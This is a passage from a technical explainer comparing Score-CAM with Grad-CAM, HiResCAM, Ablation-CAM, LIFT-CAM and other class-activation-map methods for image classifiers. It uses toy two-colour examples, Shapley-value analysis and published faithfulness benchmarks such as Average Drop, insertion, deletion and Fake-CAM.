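| Channel softmax of probabilities | 0.551 | 0.449 | 55% |
| Class softmax applied twice | 0.724 | 0.635 | 53% |

The plain difference of logits comes closest to red's share of the full image's logit, which is 73%. The comparison favours logits somewhat, because this network's logit is the sum of a red part and a green part. Probabilities understate red's lead because they flatten out near 1. Raising the logit from 1.25 to 4 adds only 0.2 to the probability, and raising it from 4.6 to 9.2 adds only about 0.01.

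The heatmaps differ even more visibly than the weights. Applying softmax over channels to the probabilities gives a weighted sum of (0.551, 0.276, 0.225, 0.449), which becomes (1, 0.16, 0, 0.69) after rescaling for display. With Algorithm 1, the displayed values were (1, 0.48, 0, 0.03). The fully green pixel goes from almost invisible to second brightest with the same network and image.

### How a class softmax separates a dog from a cat

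To support using post-softmax values, Wang and colleagues show one photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat. The heatmap for "boxer" highlights the dog whichever score they use. The heatmap for "tiger cat" highlights both animals when the weights are logits, but only the cat when they are post-softmax values, even though the network gives the cat a lower probability than the dog. One photograph is weak evidence, and the paper's main results depend on this choice because all the other experiments use post-softmax values.

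A made-up case shows how a raw logit can produce this result. Suppose that one feature map leaves only the dog visible and another leaves only the cat. With the dog visible, the logits are 12 for "boxer" and 6 for "tiger cat". With the cat visible, they are 3 and 8. The dog raises the logit for "tiger cat" because fur, eyes and pointed ears are partial evidence for many animals. If these are the only two classes, the map of the wrong animal gets the following share of the weight:

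| Channel weight | Cat's map in the "boxer" heatmap | Dog's map in the "tiger cat" heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 20% | 43% |
| Channel softmax of logits | 0.01% | 12% |
| Probability | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Channel softmax of probabilities | 27% | 27% |

Raw logits reproduce the published pattern, in which the map for "boxer" is fairly good but the map for "tiger cat" covers both animals. The class softmax fixes the "tiger cat" map by taking the competing class into account. When only the dog is visible, the logits are 6 for "tiger cat" and 12 for "boxer", so the probability of "tiger cat" falls to 0.0025. In a real ImageNet classifier, the softmax compares the target class with 999 others.

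The channel softmax of logits also separates the animals, but it does so by exaggerating the gap between the two "tiger cat" logits, 6 and 8, and it ignores the "boxer" logits. If the dog's map also had a "tiger cat" logit of 8, the channel softmax would give both maps equal weight, while the class softmax would still give the dog's map a probability of only 0.018. Since either softmax improves on raw logits in the made-up case, the published photograph can't show which one Wang and colleagues used. A channel softmax of probabilities is the least likely, because it leaves more than a quarter of the weight on the wrong animal.

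Because the probability also depends on competing classes, it has a drawback when two classes look alike. ImageNet has separate classes for "tabby" and "tiger cat". Suppose the cat's face has a logit of 8 for "tiger cat" and 10 for "tabby", while its tail has 4 and 2. Considering only these two classes, the probability of "tiger cat" is 0.12 for the face and 0.88 for the tail. The tail therefore gets about seven times the weight of the face, although the face has the higher "tiger cat" logit. That heatmap would help explain why the network predicted "tiger cat" over "tabby", but it would mislead someone who wants to know where the network detected a cat.

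### Feature maps with the same value everywhere

The division by zero in Algorithm 1 has caused errors in practice. Lightrun's *self._normalize() got NAN* describes a September 2022 report from a TorchCAM user who got NaN values, mostly with Score-CAM, and could reproduce them with a standard ResNet-18 and a photograph of a border collie. TorchCAM rescaled the feature maps in place, so the NaNs overwrote the stored maps as well as the masks. The weighted sum skipped the NaNs and came out as all zeros, and rescaling this blank heatmap for display divided by zero again.

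Gradient-based methods can have numerical problems too. In a test on 800 images, the same user got NaNs for 4.6% of them with Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121, and for 1.1% to 3.3% with other combinations of network and method.

Fernandez fixed the problem in TorchCAM by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of torchcam* lists the fix under version 0.4.0. Version 0.3.2 had already included other fixes to the Score-CAM methods, so heatmaps from older versions may not match current ones.

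InterpretDL avoids the division by leaving a constant map as it is. A map of all 0s then gives a blank masked image, while a map of all 3s multiplies the standardised image by 3, giving it far too much contrast and making the score unreliable. For feature maps taken after a ReLU, neither remedy affects the displayed heatmap, because a constant map, whatever its weight, adds the same amount to every cell, and rescaling for display subtracts that amount.

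## How does weighting by score differ from weighting by gradient?

A Grad-CAM weight is proportional to how fast the class score would rise if every value in one feature map rose slightly and nothing else changed. A Score-CAM weight reflects a much larger change, because it comes from the class score that remains when most of the image outside the map's region has faded to grey. *Score-CAM* contrasts the "local sensitivity" of gradients with the "global contribution" of a region. Eshghi and colleagues likewise warn that sensitivity is not necessarily causal contribution.

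Grad-CAM takes the feature maps as they are and considers only the layers after them. In VGG16, those are the last pooling step and the three fully connected layers. Score-CAM changes the image and reruns the whole network, so the feature maps change too. When the two methods give different results, the cause may be the size of the change, its starting point (the full image or a blank one) or the extra layers that Score-CAM includes.

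### Grad-CAM on the two-colour image

In the two-colour example, the logit is $4 \cdot \min(R, 1) + G$, and $R$ and $G$ are both 1.5. Because $R$ is above the cap of 1, making a red pixel slightly brighter or darker leaves the logit at 5.5. The derivative is therefore 0 for every cell of the red map, while it is 1 for every cell of the green map. Averaging gives Grad-CAM weights of 0 and 1, and the heatmap is

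$$0 \cdot (1,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0) + 1 \cdot (0,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 1) = (0,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 1)$$

Grad-CAM's heatmap shows only the green pixels. Score-CAM's heatmap, rescaled for display, is (1, 0.48, 0, 0.03), which is nearly the opposite. Removing all the red lowers the logit by 4, compared with 1.5 for green, so Grad-CAM leaves out the colour that affects the logit more.

This is saturation. The zero is correct for small changes, but it makes the heatmap fragile. If the red fades to 60% of its strength, $R$ falls to 0.9, below the cap, and Grad-CAM's weight for red jumps from 0 to 4. Score-CAM's weight falls only from 0.94 to 0.85.

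### Where gradients can saturate

*Score-CAM* attributes vanishing gradients to the flat ends of the sigmoid function and the flat half of ReLU. As evidence, it cites the noisy heatmaps produced by derivatives with respect to the input pixels. Those derivatives pass back through every layer, but Grad-CAM's pass back only through the layers after the feature maps. Whether Grad-CAM's weights can saturate therefore depends on those later layers.

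Gradients can't saturate at the last convolutional layer if the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, and the user explains the logit. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove that the derivative is then $w_k / Z$ for every image, where $w_k$ is the classifier's weight for channel $k$ and $Z$ is the number of positions in the map. The derivative is zero only if $w_k$ is zero, in which case the channel has no effect on the logit. Because the logit is linear in the feature maps, deleting a whole map lowers it by exactly $w_k$ times the map's mean. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end this way, so the saturation objection doesn't apply to the standard use of Grad-CAM on these networks.

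It does apply if the user explains the probability, as *Score-CAM*'s definition of Grad-CAM implies, instead of the logit that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, works out how the two gradients are related. In the notation used so far,

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A^k} = P_c \sum_{j \neq c} P_j \left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} - \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial A^k}\right)$$

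If the network is nearly certain of class $c$, every other $P_j$ is close to 0 and so is the whole sum. Cai's example is a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, to which a ResNet-18 gives a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM highlights the animal when it uses the logit but not when it uses the probability. (In exact arithmetic, rescaling the heatmap for display would undo the shrinkage, which affects all channels alike. But single-precision numbers can't distinguish $1 - 10^{-15}$ from 1, so rounding probably destroyed the pattern.)

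Explaining the probability still separates similar classes better than explaining the logit, as it does in Score-CAM, because the formula subtracts the gradients of the competing classes. On a photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat, Cai found that Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted the boxer when explaining the logit for "tiger cat", but not when explaining its probability. Cai suggests explaining the sum $S_c + \ln P_c$, in which the logit keeps the gradient from vanishing and the logarithm adds the effect of the competing classes.

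Saturation can also occur in networks with several dense layers, such as VGG16, even if the user explains the logit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that Grad-CAM's weight in such a network is a sum over paths from the feature map to the logit. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it if all its ReLUs are active. The sum can be zero because no path is active or because the active paths cancel. They cancel in the two-colour network, where the cap is $R - \text{ReLU}(R - 1)$. When $R$ is above 1, red has one path with a slope of 4 and another with a slope of −4.

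Sigmoid layers cause a different problem by shrinking the gradient. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (Omae and Takahashi, 2025) gives a formula for such networks in which each sigmoid unit with output $f$ multiplies the gradient by $f(1-f)$, which is at most 0.25 and close to 0 when $f$ is near 0 or 1. VGG16 uses ReLUs, so only the ReLU half of the objection could apply to it, and Wang and colleagues don't measure how often it does.

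### The "false confidence" objection

Wang and colleagues also object that a feature map with a higher Grad-CAM weight can contribute less to the score, a problem they call "false confidence". They picked feature maps at random, used each as a mask and recorded how much the target score rose. In their example, three maps have Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The map with the highest weight, which covers the head, raises the score least when used as a mask. They suggest that vanishing gradients and the averaging of gradients may cause the problem.

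The example shows that the two methods disagree, but not which one is right. The example uses the masked image's score to measure importance, and Score-CAM turns that same score into a weight, so Score-CAM would pass this test even if the score were a poor measure. Hiding the head and seeing how far the score fell would have been a more independent check.

The two methods also weight feature maps by different kinds of quantity. Grad-CAM uses the gradient, which is the change in class score per unit of activation, and then multiplies it by the activation to produce the class activation map. Score-CAM uses the score of a masked image, which already reflects the strength of what is visible. A weak feature can therefore have a large gradient but a small total effect on the score, even when Grad-CAM is working correctly.

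A network with no caps or thresholds makes this clear. Let the logit be $3R + G$, and let the image have red values of (0.2, 0, 0, 0) and green values of (0, 0, 0.5, 1). The logit is 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1. Grad-CAM's weights are 3 for red and 1 for green, and the masked images score 0.6 and 1.25, so red has the higher weight but the lower score. By Wang and colleagues' definition this is false confidence. Yet Grad-CAM's heatmap is

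$$3 \cdot (0.2,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0) + 1 \cdot (0,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 1) = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 1)$$

which adds up to 2.1 and gives each pixel's exact contribution to the logit. Score-CAM's weights, according to Algorithm 1, are 0.34 and 0.66, and its heatmap after rescaling is (0.10, 0, 0.5, 1). The red pixel contributes more than the half-green one but appears only a fifth as bright.

### When one region is not enough

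Score-CAM has a blind spot of its own, which is the reverse of saturation. Suppose a network needs both colours before it responds, with the logit

$$S = \text{ReLU}(R + G - 2)$$

For the usual image, with $R$ and $G$ both 1.5, the logit is 1. Removing either colour lowers it to 0, so both matter. The gradient is 1 for each colour, so Grad-CAM weights them equally and shows both. But the red-masked image, with $R = 1.25$ and $G = 0$, is below the threshold, so its logit is 0. The green-masked image and the blank baseline also have logits of 0. If the CIC itself is the weight, both weights are 0 and the heatmap is empty.

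The channel softmax only hides this failure. It turns two equal scores into two weights of 0.5, which are right here only because the colours are equally important. The problem appears when one of the maps doesn't matter. If we add a blue channel with the values (0, 1, 0, 0) that doesn't affect the logit, the blue-masked image also scores 0, so all three maps get a weight of one third and the heatmap is (0.33, 0.5, 0.17, 0.33). The brightest pixel is the one with the irrelevant blue. Grad-CAM gives blue a weight of 0, and its heatmap is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1).

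Real masks are less extreme: they have soft edges, and one map in the last convolutional layer often covers several parts of an object, so a single mask may leave enough of them visible. A real logit also rarely stays perfectly flat below a threshold. Still, a classifier that recognises a bicycle by two wheels and a frame may respond weakly to any one of these alone, and Score-CAM would then underrate all three.

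### Removing a map, or showing many at once

Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy published in 2020, also does without gradients but starts from the full image. It sets one feature map to zero inside the network, runs the remaining layers and records the new score. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' notation for the method, the weight is the relative drop:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{S - S_{\setminus k}}{S}$$

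Here $S$ is the original score and $S_{\setminus k}$ is the score without map $k$. In the original two-colour example, the weights are 4/5.5 = 0.73 for red and 1.5/5.5 = 0.27 for green, which are exactly the two colours' shares of the logit. When both colours are necessary, each has a weight of 1, and an irrelevant blue map has a weight of 0. (The division normally changes only the scale. If the original logit is negative, however, it reverses the sign of every weight, so a map that supports the class counts against it.)

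Ablation-CAM can also give different weights to channels that respond in the same place, which Score-CAM has to weight equally. For example, it can switch off a fur channel and leave an ear channel on.

But removal can also fail because of saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the standard example, a network that outputs the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, and the gradient is zero for both. Showing one input at a time gives an output of 1 in each case, so Score-CAM's approach works here, while removal and the gradient fail. Similarly, in an image with two dogs, hiding one may barely lower the score for "dog", while showing either one alone may keep it high.

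*Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies explanation methods separately by how they remove features and how they summarise the effect. To summarise the effect, a method can remove one feature, include one feature, or average over many combinations. Score-CAM is closest to including one feature at a time. This is unusual, as the only other method in that category fits a separate model to each feature. RISE, an older method that uses random masks, is the only one that averages the score over all the masks that include a given feature.

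The averaging lets RISE detect regions that affect the score only together. Suppose RISE shows or hides the red top row and the green bottom row independently, each with probability one half, and the logit is 1 when both rows are visible and 0 otherwise. The average logit is then 0.25 over all masks but 0.5 over the masks that show the top row. The same is true for the bottom row, so RISE marks both as important. Score-CAM tests each region only once, using the mask defined by its feature map, and never tests the two rows together.

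### Shapley values as channel weights

Showing a map alone and removing it from the full set are two extremes, and in the cases between them only some of the other maps are present. The Shapley value averages over all of these cases. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021) treats the feature maps as the players and the logit as the gain.

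The calculation starts with every feature map set to zero. It restores the maps one at a time in some order and records how much the logit changes when map $k$ returns. The Shapley value of map $k$ is the average of this change over all possible orders:

$$\alpha_k = \text{average over orders of } \left[F(B \cup \{k\}) - F(B)\right]$$

$B$ is the set of maps restored before $k$, and $F(B)$ is the logit when only those maps are present. The maps' Shapley values add up to the difference between the original logit and the logit with every map at zero. For example, if both colours are necessary, restoring the first colour adds 0 and restoring the second adds 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

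The table compares the four measures on the usual image, giving the value for red first and then the value for green.

| Logit | Gradient | Loss when removed | CIC when shown alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 \cdot \min(R,1) + G$ (red is saturated) | 0, 1 | 4, 1.5 | 4, 1.25 | 4, 1.5 |
| $\text{ReLU}(R + G - 2)$ (both are necessary) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $\min(R + G, 1)$ (either is sufficient) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

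Only the Shapley value is above zero for both colours in every row. Jung and Oh observe that Ablation-CAM approximates this value by considering only the case where map $k$ is restored last. Score-CAM resembles the opposite approximation, where map $k$ is restored first, except that it masks the image instead of the feature maps.

An exact calculation for VGG16 would have to cover every subset of 512 maps. Jung and Oh approximate it in two ways. The first samples random orders of the maps, which is slow. The second, LIFT-CAM, needs only one backward pass and uses DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues developed to deal with saturation. DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value for a reference input, here feature maps of all zeros. It multiplies by the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, where backpropagation would multiply by a derivative.

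In the two-colour network, as $R$ goes from 0 to 1.5, the input of the ReLU that creates the cap rises by 1.5 and its output rises by 0.5. The ratio of output change to input change is 1/3, while the ReLU's derivative at the end point is 1. Using the ratio instead of the derivative changes the rate for red from 0 to $4 \cdot (1 - 1/3) = 8/3$. Multiplying this rate by the 1.5 units of red gives a contribution of 4, which is the Shapley value.

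LIFT-CAM's values are exact if all the layers after the feature maps are linear, as in ResNets, but otherwise they can be wrong. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that for the minimum of two inputs, the DeepLIFT rule that LIFT-CAM uses gives all the credit to the smaller input. With inputs of 3 and 2, it assigns 0 and 2, but the Shapley values are both 1.

Jung and Oh computed each method's channel weights for 500 ImageNet images on VGG16 and compared them with Shapley values estimated from 10,000 random orders. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

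| Method | Cosine similarity to Shapley values |
|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 |

Ablation-CAM's high similarity suggests that the feature maps interact little in VGG16's dense layers, because removing a map from the full set has nearly the same relative effect as removing it does on average over all orders. If so, interactions are probably not the main reason for Score-CAM's low similarity. Masking the image is a more likely reason, since it gives the same weight to all channels that respond in the same place. If Jung and Oh used the channel softmax, it would also lower the similarity, because it makes every weight positive while Shapley values can be negative.

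Grad-CAM's 0.489 is harder to interpret because a Grad-CAM weight is a rate, while a Shapley value is a total contribution. On a ResNet, the Grad-CAM weight is $w_k / Z$ and the Shapley value is $w_k$ times the map's mean. Both are exact, but they aren't proportional unless all the maps have the same mean.

This difference also raises a doubt about using Shapley values as channel weights. The class activation map multiplies each weight by the feature map, so a weight that already includes the map's strength counts that strength twice. For the network with the logit $3R + G$, the Shapley values are 0.6 and 1.5, and the heatmap is (0.12, 0, 0.75, 1.5), whereas the pixels' true contributions are (0.6, 0, 0.5, 1). Ablation-CAM has the same problem. Dividing each Shapley value by the sum of its feature map would fix the double counting in this example, because the weights would then be 3 and 1,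 the same as Grad-CAM's.

### One number for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM all multiply each feature map by a single number. A single number is exact when global average pooling follows the map, because pooling treats all locations alike, but a dense layer can use the same feature differently in different places. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with a value of 2, and the classifier multiplies the first by 3 and the second by −1. The logit is 6 − 2 = 4. Grad-CAM averages the two derivatives, 3 and −1, to get a weight of 1 and a heatmap of (2, 2). The heatmap shows the second cell as supporting the class, although it lowers the score. Score-CAM may give the map a different weight, but it would also make the two cells equally bright.

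HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's alternative, skips the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own derivative and then adds up the channels:

$$\text{heatmap} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \circ A^k\right)$$

In the example, this gives (6, −2) before the ReLU, and these values add up to the logit. Draelos and Carin prove that the same holds, apart from a constant bias, for any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer, because the products in the formula are the terms that the layer adds up. This isn't guaranteed for VGG16, which has three fully connected layers. HiResCAM also doesn't prevent saturation. On the two-colour image, all the cells of a map have the same derivative, so the heatmap is (0, 0, 0.5, 1), as with Grad-CAM.

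Draelos and Carin also asked crowd workers to compare Grad-CAM's and HiResCAM's heatmaps for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For "dog", they judged Grad-CAM's area larger in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%. Because the network ended in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM's maps were provably the accurate ones, and Grad-CAM's looked better to people partly because of averaging. In chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes made it look as if a network had used the heart or the body wall to detect a lung abnormality, whereas HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

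LayerCAM also keeps a separate derivative for each cell but sets the negative ones to zero before multiplying, as Cai's formula shows. Suppose that at one location, one channel contributes 6 to the score and another contributes −6. HiResCAM's value there is 0, and LayerCAM's is 6. LayerCAM therefore shows where there is some evidence for the class, even if the evidence against it there is stronger.

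Cai connects these methods to Shapley values differently from LIFT-CAM, treating each grid cell, with its values from all channels, as a player. If the score changes linearly with the feature maps, a cell's Shapley value is exactly its HiResCAM value, and Grad-CAM is a version that averages over space. Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds a correction from second derivatives, which describe how the effect of one cell depends on the others, and then averages over space as Grad-CAM does. The correction requires one extra backward pass.

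For VGG16 or a ResNet, the correction works only through the softmax in Cai's combined score, $S_c + \ln P_c$. Layers made of weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling are linear except at isolated kinks, so the second derivatives of the logit are zero almost everywhere. The correction wouldn't help with the two-colour image, where red would still have a weight of 0. In Cai's tests with a ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet images, ShapleyCAM scored 78.77 out of 100 on a composite measure and Grad-CAM scored 78.64.

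A recent proof puts a figure on what Grad-CAM's averaging loses. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, arrange all the derivatives in a matrix $G$, with one row per cell and one column per channel. Let $W$ be the matrix of weights that a method actually uses, and let $\Delta A$ be a small change in the feature maps. The true change in the score is approximately $\langle G, \Delta A \rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries, and the weights predict $\langle W, \Delta A \rangle$. The error has an upper limit:

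$$\left|\langle G, \Delta A \rangle - \langle W, \Delta A \rangle\right| \le \|G - W\| \cdot \|\Delta A\|$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Grad-CAM replaces each column of $G$ by its mean. In the example with derivatives of 3 and −1, $W$ is (1, 1) and $G - W$ is (2, −2), so averaging loses 8/10 of the squared size of the gradient.

Grad-CAM's $W$ has rank one because all its columns are multiples of the same flat spatial pattern. A singular value decomposition finds the rank-one matrix closest to $G$, whose pattern needn't be flat. Grad-CAM's limit on the error therefore can't be lower than the limit for that matrix. The two are equal only if a flat pattern is the best one, as it is when global average pooling follows directly.

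The proof in *SVD-Fusion CAM* compares Grad-CAM with only the best rank-one estimate, although the abstract says that Grad-CAM's error is larger than that of "any" such estimate. The proof also covers only the upper limit of the error, not the error for a particular change. For example, if all the cells of a map rise by the same amount, Grad-CAM's prediction is exact to first order, while the best rank-one matrix may be wrong.

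Among all methods that use one number per channel, the mean derivative minimises $\|G - W\|$, so no choice of Score-CAM weights can give a limit below Grad-CAM's. The proof covers only small changes, though, which Score-CAM isn't meant to predict.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use the decomposition to build a method that falls between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM by keeping only the few strongest spatial patterns in the gradient. They measured how concentrated each heatmap was on the tumour in brain scans, where a uniform map scores 1. With a single layer, the new method scored 2.19, HiResCAM 2.02 and Grad-CAM 1.65. A smaller first-order error can't explain the lead over HiResCAM, which keeps the whole gradient and so has no such error. The strongest pattern held only 30–35% of the gradient's squared size and the first five held 63–69%, so the new method's heatmaps were more concentrated on tumours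 even though it discarded much of what the network's score depended on.

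## Are Score-CAM's maps more faithful than those of gradient-based methods?

Score-CAM outperforms Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on most published tests of faithfulness, but its largest lead is on a test that closely resembles how it sets its weights. Its lead is smaller on other tests, and Grad-CAM did better in one controlled comparison. All of these tests are indirect, because there is no record of which pixels the network used.

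### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a pretrained VGG16, using images from the ImageNet validation set. Their first two measures, Average Drop and Average Increase, come from *Grad-CAM++*. Both multiply the image by its heatmap and run the network on the result. If $p_i$ is the class probability for the full image $i$, $o_i$ the probability for the masked image and $N$ the number of images, then

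$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \frac{\max(0,\ p_i - o_i)}{p_i}$$

A lower value is better, and a rise in probability counts as a drop of zero. Average Increase is the percentage of images for which $o_i$ is higher than $p_i$, so a higher value is better.

In the two-colour example, with one rival class whose logit is always 0, the full image has a probability of 0.996. Multiplying the image by Score-CAM's displayed heatmap, (1, 0.48, 0, 0.03), lowers the probability to 0.983, a drop of 1.3%. Multiplying it by Grad-CAM's heatmap, (0, 0, 0.5, 1), hides all the red and lowers the probability to 0.777, a drop of 22%.

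Wang and colleagues tested the methods on 2,000 randomly chosen images. They set half of the pixels in each heatmap to zero so no method could reveal more than half of an image.

Deletion and insertion, two measures from *RISE*, use only the pixels' ranking by importance. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability as they disappear. The score is the area under this curve, and a low area is good because it means the network relied on the pixels removed first. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, and a high area is good. Wang and colleagues changed 1% of the pixels at each step and again averaged over 2,000 images.

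Deleting the two-colour image's pixels in Score-CAM's order lowers the logit from 5.5 to 3.5, 1.5, 0.5 and then 0. Deleting them in Grad-CAM's order lowers it from 5.5 to 4.5, 4, 2 and then 0. Grad-CAM gives the fully red and half-red pixels the same value of 0, and this order assumes the fully red one is deleted first. The logit falls faster in Score-CAM's order, so Score-CAM has the better deletion score.

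The last measure is the energy-based pointing game, which *Score-CAM* introduced. It is the share of the heatmap's total value that falls inside the box an annotator drew around the object. Wang and colleagues used 500 images, each with a single box for the target class that covered no more than half of the image.

| | Mask | RISE | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 63.5% | 47.0% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 31.5% |
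| Average Increase (higher is better) | 5.29% | 14.0% | 19.6% | 18.9% | 30.6% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | | | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | | | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.386 |
| Energy inside the box (higher is better) | 56.1% | 36.3% | 48.1% | 49.3% | 63.7% |

Mask, a perturbation method by Fong and Vedaldi, learns a mask for each image by optimisation. Score-CAM does best in every row, but the size of its lead varies widely. Its Average Drop is about a third lower than Grad-CAM's, while its insertion score is only 8% higher. *Score-CAM* gives no margins of error for these averages.

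The last row measures how much of a heatmap's energy falls inside the box, which is different from faithfulness. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap has much of its energy outside the box. Mask has the second-best result for energy inside the box but the worst Average Drop. The energy score also depends on the size of the box. A uniform heatmap scores the box's share of the image, which could be up to 50% here. The concentration score that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used on brain scans corrects for this by dividing the energy inside the target region by the region's share of the image.

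Zeng, Yan and colleagues (2022) found a smaller lead for Score-CAM when they tested the same methods on VGG16 in *Abs-CAM*, a paper presenting a competing method. On 500 images, with half of the pixels masked out as in the original experiment, Average Drop was 35.6% for Score-CAM, 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 40.8% for Grad-CAM++. Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 16.3 originally. On 5,500 images, Score-CAM's insertion score was 0.493 and Grad-CAM's was 0.463, but their deletion scores were almost identical, at 0.110 and 0.111.

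### Why Average Drop favours Score-CAM

Score-CAM gives a feature map a high weight if the class scores highly when the network runs on the image multiplied by that map. Average Drop evaluates a heatmap in the same way, by multiplying the image by the heatmap and measuring the class score. If both mask the standardised image, they also replace the hidden parts with the same grey. Grad-CAM computes its weights from gradients and never runs the network on a masked image.

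Score-CAM's weighting and the Average Drop test overlap most when the channel softmax gives one feature map nearly all the weight. The rescaled heatmap is then almost identical to that map's mask, so the test nearly repeats the forward pass that produced the weight.

Usually, many feature maps share the weight. Score-CAM tests each map separately, while Average Drop tests their weighted sum, so a small drop isn't guaranteed. A small drop means that the highlighted region is sufficient for the network to recognise the class, but not that the region is necessary or that its brightest part matters most.

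Insertion has some of the same bias, because it also measures how well the network does with only part of the image. Deletion has less, since it starts from the full image and removes the evidence. The results on VGG16 fit this pattern. Zeng and colleagues found a clear lead for Score-CAM on insertion and almost none on deletion. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test, in which Score-CAM was well ahead of Grad-CAM++ on insertion (47.0% against 36.6%) but slightly behind on deletion (9.5% against 8.8%, where lower is better).

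Deletion can also mislead, because a photograph with scattered pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data. The probability may fall because the image looks strange, not because the network needed those pixels. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues consider this worse for medical scans than for ordinary photographs, because local texture in scans carries diagnostic information.

### Fake-CAM

A more basic flaw of Average Drop is that it rarely penalizes a heatmap for revealing more of the image. Poppi and colleagues demonstrated this with Fake-CAM, a deliberately meaningless method whose heatmap is 1 everywhere except the top left pixel, which is 0. The heatmap is the same for every image, network and class, so it explains nothing, but multiplying an image by it leaves the image almost unchanged.

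(The published formula for Fake-CAM gives every feature map a weight of one divided by the number of maps. Taken literally, this would produce the average feature map and not a grid of ones. The results match the grid of ones.)

Poppi and colleagues ran Fake-CAM and the real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. These are the results for two of their six networks:

| | Average Drop: VGG16 | Average Drop: ResNet-50 | Average Increase: VGG16 | Average Increase: ResNet-50 |
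|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15% | 0.38% | 45.51% | 47.54% |
| Score-CAM | 26.13% | 8.61% | 24.75% | 46.00% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88% | 12.82% | 20.10% | 40.63% |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42% | 32.99% | 5.92% | 24.27% |

Fake-CAM's Average Increase is close to 50% because blacking out one corner raises or lowers the class probability by a tiny amount, more or less at random, and Average Increase counts every rise, however small. In Poppi and colleagues' results, Score-CAM had a higher Average Increase than Fake-CAM on two of the six networks (47.93% versus 43.98% on ResNet-101, and 47.70% versus 42.43% on ResNeXt-101), although they write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both measures for all six.

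Muting half of the pixels gave the original experiment some protection against this trick, because it stopped a heatmap from revealing the whole image. Brighter heatmaps still had some advantage. Among the remaining pixels, a heatmap with values close to 1 shows the photograph at nearly full contrast, while one that fades quickly from its peak leaves most of the photograph grey.

Score-CAM's heatmaps tend to be brighter than Grad-CAM's. In the test by Poppi and colleagues, the average brightness on ResNet-50 was 42% for Score-CAM and 22% for Grad-CAM, which could explain a good part of the difference in Average Drop. Brightness can't explain Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM++ on VGG16, where Score-CAM's heatmaps were darker (20% against 26%) but still had a smaller Average Drop.

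### Two proposed replacements

Poppi and colleagues combined Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the average brightness just mentioned, and a good heatmap keeps it low. For Coherency, they multiply the image by its heatmap, compute a second heatmap from the masked image and correlate the two. The correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is high if the method highlights the same region both times. With all three measures expressed as fractions, the combined score is their harmonic mean:

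$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}}$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero if any of its parts is. Fake-CAM has perfect Coherency and almost no drop, but its Complexity is 100%, so its ADCC is 0.01 out of 100.

Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023) proposed a different measure, Average Gain, in *Opti-CAM*. *JAFAR* (2025), a paper on enlarging feature maps that uses the measure, describes it as the improvement in confidence when the network is given the masked image instead of the full one. Average Gain measures how much the probability rises, whereas Average Increase measures only how often it does, so the tiny rises that Fake-CAM causes should produce very little Average Gain.

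Average Gain still multiplies the image by the heatmap, so it resembles Score-CAM's method just as Average Drop does. It is even closer to Opti-CAM, which chooses its channel weights for each image to make the masked image's logit as high as possible. *poster optiCAM* (2023), by the same researchers, also warns in its abstract that localising an object and explaining a classifier are not necessarily aligned. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues accepted Zhang and colleagues' critique and left Average Drop and Average Increase out of their 2026 evaluation.

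### How much depends on the set-up

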